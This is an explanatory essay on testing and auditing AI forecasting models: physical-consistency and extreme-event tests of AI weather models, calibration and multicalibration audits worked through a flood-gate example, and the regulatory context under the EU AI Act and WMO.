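Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather, an early AI model. In one, they added a constant source of tropical heat to a steady, averaged atmosphere, a setup unlike anything in the training data. The model produced the textbook wind pattern near the heating and large waves that spread towards the poles. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a similar success with highly artificial starting conditions for ocean waves.

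*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports a test of four AI weather models. Researchers inserted perfect values of temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether the model's other variables also improved, as they should if it has learned how the variables depend on one another. The two models built as general-purpose "foundation" models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics. The paper describes some of the models as promising for testing new satellite designs with little computation and others as not yet ready.

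Tests with very small disturbances are less reassuring. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, started forecasts from states with progressively smaller differences and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, whereas in AI models differences of every size grew at about the same moderate rate.

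If errors in a simulated atmosphere doubled every day, whatever their size, making the starting measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. In the real atmosphere the gain would be far smaller. A user who asked the simulator how much forecasts would improve with better instruments could therefore get an answer that is much too optimistic.

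Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. Physics-based calculations break down when run backwards, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. Yet a network predicted past weather with some skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for future weather. The researchers attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without the rapid error growth that comes with them, which also improves their forecasts.

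Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps, and the results fit this explanation. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to build up. Stronger evidence comes from twelve networks of identical design, trained on a simplified system with large and small motions. The networks trained on all the motions at the finest time step had the most realistic error growth, but they predicted the large motions about seven times worse than the networks trained only on large motions at long intervals.

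As with the planets, the more physical model made worse forecasts. Pangu-Weather with long steps is a reasonable choice for forecasting next week's weather, and its response to tropical heating supports using it for similar what-if questions, ideally followed by a check with a physics-based model. Its success with tropical heating is little evidence of how well it simulates error growth, which it gets wrong.

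### Withholding the strongest storms

Another test removes extreme events from the training data to see whether a model can extrapolate to them from weaker ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. They deleted every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another on data with the same number of samples removed but every strong cyclone kept. They trained five separate copies of each version.

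The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, while almost all forecasts from the other versions reached Category 5. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version weakened the storm towards intensities found in that data. Its scores for global weather and for weaker cyclones were about as good as those of the other versions, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

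Two other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both predicted strong storms in that basin much better than the version trained without strong cyclones from any basin, so the model had applied some of what it learned from other basins. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help because a different process drives them.

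Sun and colleagues also checked a balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. Even the version trained on full data violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, although it forecast storm strength much better than the version trained without strong storms. Neither a check of physical consistency nor a test on unseen storms can therefore replace the other.

This design gives strong evidence about extrapolation, because the researchers know exactly what the training data left out. But training 25 models is expensive, and the result applies directly to only one model and one kind of event, though Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports better results for StormGen, which generates rainfall. Its makers fixed the rule for withholding severe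 storms before generating any storms, and the generated storms agreed with the withheld ones. However, StormGen's users specify how intense a storm should be, and generating a storm of a given intensity is easier than predicting that an ordinary storm will become extreme.

### Scoring record-breaking weather

Researchers can test a model without retraining it by scoring it on events more extreme than any in its training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same location in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based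 forecast.

The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all weather, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew steadily with the margin by which a record was broken. Scoring only observed extremes favours models that exaggerate, so Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

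In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply that the comparison was unfair because training on squared error made the AI models forecast blurred averages, while HRES is one realistic run. The earlier wind example, with a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and outcome, supports them. In that example, the blurred forecast falls short of an extreme outcome by 64% on average, and the realistic forecast by 40%. In absolute terms, both shortfalls grow as the outcome gets more extreme, and the blurred forecast's grows faster, so the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found can arise without any failure to extrapolate.

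Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts of record heat in 2022. For records three days ahead, FGN's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, so most of that gap arose because the physics-based ensemble was too narrow or too cool. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than either AI model.

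The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses each contained more than 600,000 records for 2022, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models lost most of their lead, and sometimes fell behind, when they were scored against ERA5. They were ahead again when scored against data from 5,778 weather stations, where FGN's improvement was 10% for records three days ahead.

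These results justify using the AI ensembles to forecast record heat like that of 2022. They are weaker evidence about whether the models can extrapolate, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, because the records are local. A temperature that breaks London's record may be common in southern Spain, and a model may have learned from the heat there. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar explanation for GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which may have resembled past extremes in other regions.

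Cyclones remain harder to forecast than heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. In 2025, FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. FGN and GenCast both largely reproduced how wind and pressure vary together, but their strongest winds were too weak. An emergency planner could reasonably use FGN to decide where to prepare for a cyclone, but should not rely on its peak winds to decide how strong a shelter must be.

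## Auditing a model against what its users wanted

Whether a model is good enough, as with the cyclone forecasts, depends on what people use it to decide. An audit therefore has to start from those decisions. The model holds no record of them, or of what a wrong forecast costs anyone, so someone has to write them down. A full audit has six steps:

1. List who uses the forecasts, what they decide, what each kind of mistake costs them, and which groups of people or cases matter.
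2. Compare that list with the model's actual target, form of output and loss.
3. Test calibration near the probabilities at which decisions change, and within each group.
4. Check whether successive forecasts of the same moment agree.
5. Calculate what users save compared with a simple alternative to the model.
6. Keep checking after deployment, and decide some cases without the forecast for comparison.

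### From users' costs to the model's specification

In the flood gate example, the river authority pays 10,000 to close the gate and loses 200,000 if it is open during a flood, so its threshold is 5%. The landowner downstream has a threshold of 50%. Suppose there is also a campsite on the bank that can pay 1,000 to move its caravans and avoid 10,000 in damage, so its threshold is 10%. The groups might include mornings with melting snow and mornings with heavy rain, because snowmelt and rain cause floods in different ways.

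The second step needs the model's documentation but no outcomes. The model might predict the river's level at a gauge far upstream of the gate. It might return only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, so users can't tell a 4% chance of a flood from a 6% chance, because the flood level lies above the highest quantile in both cases. If its makers trained it on squared error, it reports an average level, which can be well below flood level on a dangerous morning. Good test scores don't rule out any of these faults. The hospital model that predicted costs instead of illness would have failed at this step.

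### A thousand mornings at the flood gate

Suppose the model passes the first two steps, and the authority has the model's forecasts and the outcomes for 1,000 flood-season mornings. The model forecast 4% on half of them and 20% on the other half. A gauge records every flood whether the gate is open or closed, so the authority can work out what either choice would have cost. Bold figures show what the authority actually paid.

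| Forecast | Mornings | Floods expected | Floods observed | Cost with gate open | Cost with gate closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 35 | **7.0 million** | 5.0 million |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 85 | 17.0 million | **5.0 million** |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 24.0 million | 10.0 million |

The forecasts implied 120 floods and 120 occurred, so a check that pools all the forecasts shows no error. But floods occurred on 7% of the mornings with a 4% forecast. The authority left the gate open on those mornings, which cost 2.0 million more than closing it would have. Floods occurred on 17% of the mornings with a 20% forecast, but that error did the authority no harm because both figures are above its threshold for closing the gate.

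Chance could explain some of this. If the true probability was 4% and the mornings were independent, the number of floods would have a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. The excess of 15 floods is about 3.4 standard deviations, and chance would produce an excess this large in roughly one audit in 1,000. The shortfall on the 20% mornings is only 1.7 standard deviations.

But the authority's decision depends on whether the probability is above 5%, and the evidence for that is weaker. If the probability were 5%, the authority should expect 25 floods with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 35 floods is only 2.1 standard deviations above the expected number.

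A flood that lasts three days also adds three to the count, even though it is one event. If every flood lasted three days, the standard deviations would be about √3 times as large, and the two results would fall from 3.4 and 2.1 standard errors to 2.0 and 1.2. An auditor should count separate floods, or compare whole weeks, before calling either result significant.

The authority's best estimate from these data is 7%, so leaving the gate open carries an expected loss of 14,000. Closing it on the 4% mornings is the better choice while more data come in.

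### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose snow was melting on 200 of the mornings with a 4% forecast, and 26 of the 35 floods came on those mornings. Floods then occurred on 13% of the mornings with snowmelt and 3% of those without. Raising every 4% forecast to 7% would make the forecasts calibrated, but they would still be too low for mornings with snowmelt and too high for the others. Closing the gate only when snow was melting would have cost 3.8 million, with 2.0 million for closures and 1.8 million for the nine remaining floods.

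Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to address the complaint "Your forecasts are right on average but wrong for people like me," which can be true of forecasts that meet ordinary calibration. In the paper's example, a lender can give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for the community, but they harm its reliable borrowers. If a simple rule can identify those borrowers from the data, the collection can include them as a group, and the lender's forecasts then fail multicalibration.

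Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a method for correcting a finished model. It finds a group and a forecast value where the forecast and the frequency differ, shifts those forecasts, and repeats until no large gap remains. They prove that this can make a model multicalibrated without losing accuracy, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could still object that the forecaster gave its sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reject this complaint because nobody could have told the first city's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

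An auditor who searches a record after the event can find a group that did badly, if only by chance. Testing 20 groups at the usual 5% level produces one false alarm on average. It is safer to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, or to confirm a surprising result on new data.

Groups can also be times of day or lead times. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* describes cases where large errors at different hours of the day cancelled out in the pooled figures.

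### Costs that match the forecast

The authority also complains that it paid 12.0 million, when it would have paid 9.0 million if the forecasts had been right. The 9.0 million consists of 4.0 million for floods on the 4% mornings and 5.0 million for closures on the others.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a property that rules this out. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for a set of users if, for each user's costs and each decision rule in the set,

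average cost if outcomes followed the forecasts = average cost with the real outcomes.

Users can therefore work out their average loss in advance, and no other rule in the set would have given them a lower average loss than taking the forecasts at face value. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". Both hold on average, but not necessarily on any single morning.

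In these terms, the pooled check is a very weak test because it protects only people who ignore the forecasts. For someone who never closes the gate, the forecasts implied a cost of 24.0 million, exactly what the floods would have cost. Zhao and colleagues show that other familiar tests also cover narrow sets of users. For example, a test of how often a model's top answer is right, given its confidence, covers people who choose between accepting that answer and saying "I don't know".

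Decision calibration is most useful when there are many possible outcomes. A model that recognises skin diseases gives a probability for each disease, and checking every combination of probabilities would take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao and colleagues prove that checking decision calibration for a doctor who chooses between a few treatments takes much less data, an amount that grows only polynomially with the numbers of treatments and diseases. Their correction improved decisions based on images of skin lesions without harming the model's accuracy. Computing time may still be a problem, since *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when users have only two actions.

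### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

The broadest of these properties addresses the complaint that the historical record refutes the forecasts. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board reviewing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files marked with outcomes that are either real or simulated by drawing at random from the program's probabilities. In the simulated case, a patient with a forecast of 70% has a 70% chance of being marked as a survivor. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if every test in the class gives a positive result almost equally often on real and simulated outcomes.

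The flood model fails a simple test of this kind, which is positive when a flood follows a 4% forecast. The test was positive on 35 of the 1,000 mornings, but would be positive on only about 20 if floods occurred with the forecast probabilities.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for an auditor:

| What the auditor receives | What passing the tests amounts to |
|---|---|
| Cases and outcomes | Roughly, correct averages in every group |
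| The forecasts as well | Roughly, multicalibration |
| The ability to request forecasts for invented cases | A stronger property |
| The program's code | The strongest property |

An auditor with the third level of access could take the data from a real morning, add rain upstream and check that the model's probability of a flood doesn't fall. The historical record may not contain two mornings that differ only in how much rain fell upstream.

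Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that a model may have to be far more complex to pass all efficient tests at the top two levels than at the lower two. They see this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk-scoring programs, such as those used by American courts, instead of showing auditors only past predictions. The result also suggests that no practical model will pass every such test, so the auditor has to choose tests that matter to users.

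A model that passes may still not give the true probabilities. If every outcome is determined in advance but no feasible calculation can predict it, and half the cases turn out each way, a forecast of 50% for everyone passes, although each true probability is 0 or 1.

### How much a finite record can show

Real models rarely give just two probabilities, so an auditor needs some way to group them. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, group forecasts into ranges, because most decisions depend on whether a probability is above a threshold. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest value, over all ranges of forecasts, of

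|events observed − events expected| / number of cases.

For the flood model, this error is 15/1,000, or 0.015. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no adjustment that keeps the forecasts in the same order can save a user with a threshold more than twice this error, as a share of the loss at stake. Over 1,000 mornings, the authority could therefore save at most 2 × 0.015 × 200,000 × 1,000 = 6.0 million. The available saving was 2.0 million, so the limit is correct but loose.

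The measure can work on finite data only if it is restricted to adjustments that keep the forecasts in order. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that, for users who take exact probabilities at face value, no measure can both cover every possible adjustment and approach zero on large samples of calibrated forecasts. They propose that users round the forecasts before acting. The simplest version uses about as many rounding steps as the cube root of the number of cases, which gives ten steps for 1,000 mornings. Every forecast below 10% would then become 0, which is useless to an authority with a threshold of 5%. They also propose a softer form of rounding that needs less data. For the flood gate, the restriction that Rossellini and colleagues use rules out little that matters, since nobody would sensibly close the gate at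 8% and open it at 30%.

Adding groups raises the amount of data needed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when the list of groups grows as the permitted average error ε shrinks, learning multicalibrated forecasts takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. With a short, fixed list, the rate stays at 1/ε², which is another reason to agree on the groups with users at the start.

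An auditor can also face a harder task than the developer. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that for some large collections of groups, measuring how far a given model falls short of multicalibration takes more computation than building a multicalibrated model.

### Events too rare to count

Suppose the model also gives a 1% chance each year of a flood high enough to overtop the closed gate. The authority's 50 years of records show no such flood. A record like this has a 61% chance of occurring if the true probability is 1% and a 36% chance if it is 2%, so it is only weak evidence for 1% over 2%.

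Distinguishing a 1% yearly chance of flooding from a 2% chance by two standard errors takes nearly 400 years of records, because √(0.01 × 0.99 / n), where n is the number of years, must be about 0.005. The river, its banks and the climate would change long before then. Pooling 400 rivers for one year doesn't solve the problem, because a single storm can flood many of them. The forecasts could also be right on average across the rivers but wrong for this one.

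An auditor can't check a forecast of a once-a-century flood by counting outcomes, but can test the model on smaller floods and run the kinds of experiments researchers have run on weather models, with disturbed inputs and withheld storms. If the model does well on these, the 1% forecast is more credible, but it is still an extrapolation and the audit should label it as one.

### Successive forecasts of the same morning

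The authority may see a forecast for Friday on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If the probability keeps crossing 5%, staff repeatedly prepare to close the gate and then stand down. *AliO* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) found that leading models for long-range time-series forecasting often disagree with their own earlier forecasts of the same moment. Ordinary error measures can't detect this, because they compare each forecast only with the outcome. Penalising this disagreement during training improved agreement by up to 58.2% on a new measure, and forecasts were as accurate as before or more so.

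Agreement among a model's forecasts isn't enough, since a model that always reports the base rate produces forecasts that agree perfectly. A good forecast changes when new evidence arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If Monday's forecast for Friday is 10%, Tuesday's may be 5% or 25%, but over many such cases it should average 10%.

There is also a limit to how much forecasts should move. If a forecaster uses all its evidence correctly and forgets none of it, the squared changes between successive forecasts, from the first forecast p through to the outcome (0 or 1), add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 10%, that is 0.09. In the sequence 10%, 30%, 10%, 30%, the squared changes add up to 0.12 before Friday. One such sequence proves nothing, but if the average over many Fridays is well above 0.09, some of the movement is noise.

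### Value against a simple alternative

Floods came on 12% of the mornings, so without any forecast the authority would do best to close the gate every day, at a cost of 10.0 million. It paid 12.0 million by following the model. Perfect foresight would have cost 1.2 million. The model's value, the share of the possible saving that it captured, was therefore

(10.0 − 12.0) / (10.0 − 1.2) = −0.23.

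The authority would have been better off without the model, even though the model's Brier score of 0.1040 is slightly better than the 0.1056 for always forecasting 12%. This can happen because the Brier score averages over users with every threshold, and the authority is only one of them.

The next table gives the value for three users, before and after two possible corrections.

| Forecasts | River authority (5%) | Campsite (10%) | Landowner (50%) |
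|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Recalibrated to 7% and 17% | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Also split by snowmelt on the 4% mornings | **0.14** | **0.24** | 0 |

Recalibration stops the model from harming the authority but doesn't make it useful, because both forecasts are now above 5% and the gate is always closed. Splitting by snowmelt makes it useful by identifying mornings when the gate can safely stay open. The campsite benefited from the start, since its threshold lies between 7% and 17%. The corrections were tested on the same mornings used to make them, so the authority should expect somewhat less benefit in future than these figures show.

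Gopalan and colleagues give some support to using a single correction for everyone. They prove that a standard recalibration method comes close to the best order-preserving correction for all users at once, however each user weighs different errors.

Ensemble size can also matter more to the authority than the usual scores suggest. The Brier score improves little beyond 30 to 50 members, as Richardson reports in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, but users with low ratios of cost to loss can gain a lot from larger ensembles. With 50 members, the forecast probability can be 4% or 6% but nothing in between, so a difference of one member can determine whether the gate closes.

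### Checking after deployment

The authority could compare its options because closing the gate doesn't change the level of the river. A hospital can't do this, because treatment changes whether the patient has a heart attack.

To interpret a model's scores after deployment, an auditor also needs a record of what people did before. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, suppose doctors treat only patients with a high predicted risk, and the model then becomes better at separating patients who fall ill from those who don't. The model has done harm if doctors previously treated nobody, but good if they previously treated everyone.

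A randomised trial that withholds the forecast in some cases is more reliable, but it can need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in heart attacks from 10% to 8%, a hospital needs about 3,200 patients in each group. Withholding the forecast is defensible only while nobody knows whether the forecast helps, so the hospital should decide in advance what evidence would end the trial. The cases decided without the forecast are also useful for retraining, because the model hasn't influenced them.

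Each update to the model or its inputs calls for new checks, since even a better starting analysis made AIFS forecasts worse.

### What inspecting the internals adds

An auditor with the code and parameters can run any query, and so can do everything possible at the third level. The auditor can also answer questions about honesty that can't be answered from outcomes. The code shows whether software alters the forecast before users see it, the point in dispute over The Weather Channel's 20%. Training records show whether developers chose between versions by their results after deployment, a practice that can reward a model for influencing outcomes.

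Examining the network's internal activity is harder. Suppose an auditor finds where the flood model represents snow depth, removes that signal and sees almost no change in the forecasts. This would help explain the model's errors on snowmelt mornings and give the authority a reason to expect more errors after a snowy winter. Finding the signal without removing it would show much less, as with the force in the network that predicted orbits.

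Inspecting the network can't replace counting outcomes where that is possible, because a diagram of the network won't show whether a 4% forecast should have been 7%. Inspection could add most for a once-a-century flood, where the auditor has few outcomes and needs some other reason to trust or doubt the model's extrapolation.

### Who can require an audit

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A large base language model can meet both conditions before anyone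 tunes it to follow instructions.

Weather models probably don't count as general-purpose. The law-firm article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the guidelines cite weather modelling as an example of a defined task likely to fall outside the scope. A time-series model that returns only numbers doesn't fit the criterion either. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI depend on what a system does, not on whether its model is general-purpose.

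For models that do count, the European Commission's list of duties includes giving information to companies that build the model into their own systems and having a policy on copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control. None of these duties is an audit of the kind described here, because none requires a provider to show a particular user that the model's probabilities are right near that user's threshold.

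Meteorologists have standards for forecasts but little power over private developers. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, calls rigorous verification essential before AI products are used operationally. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* says that its expert bodies are still developing ways to compare AI and physics-based systems, including how physically consistent they are and how well they perform in different regions and events. It also says that national weather services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings. In November 2025, WMO published a non-binding call for public, private and academic organisations to work together on AI forecasting.

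In a WMO pilot project in Malawi that resembles the audit above, forecasters run an AI model themselves, compare its forecasts with their existing ones and assess whether it is useful for early warnings. Smart Water Magazine describes WMO guidelines for verifying forecasts of river flow at particular locations, and these guidelines would suit the river authority.

Industry regulators may have stronger powers, like those New York's regulators invoked against UnitedHealth. A river authority that buys forecasts has no such power and should put its audit rights in the contract. The authority needs an archive of every forecast, with its time of issue and model version, and the right to run its own queries. The supplier should also have to announce updates early enough for the authority to test the new version on data from past mornings before relying on it for the gate.
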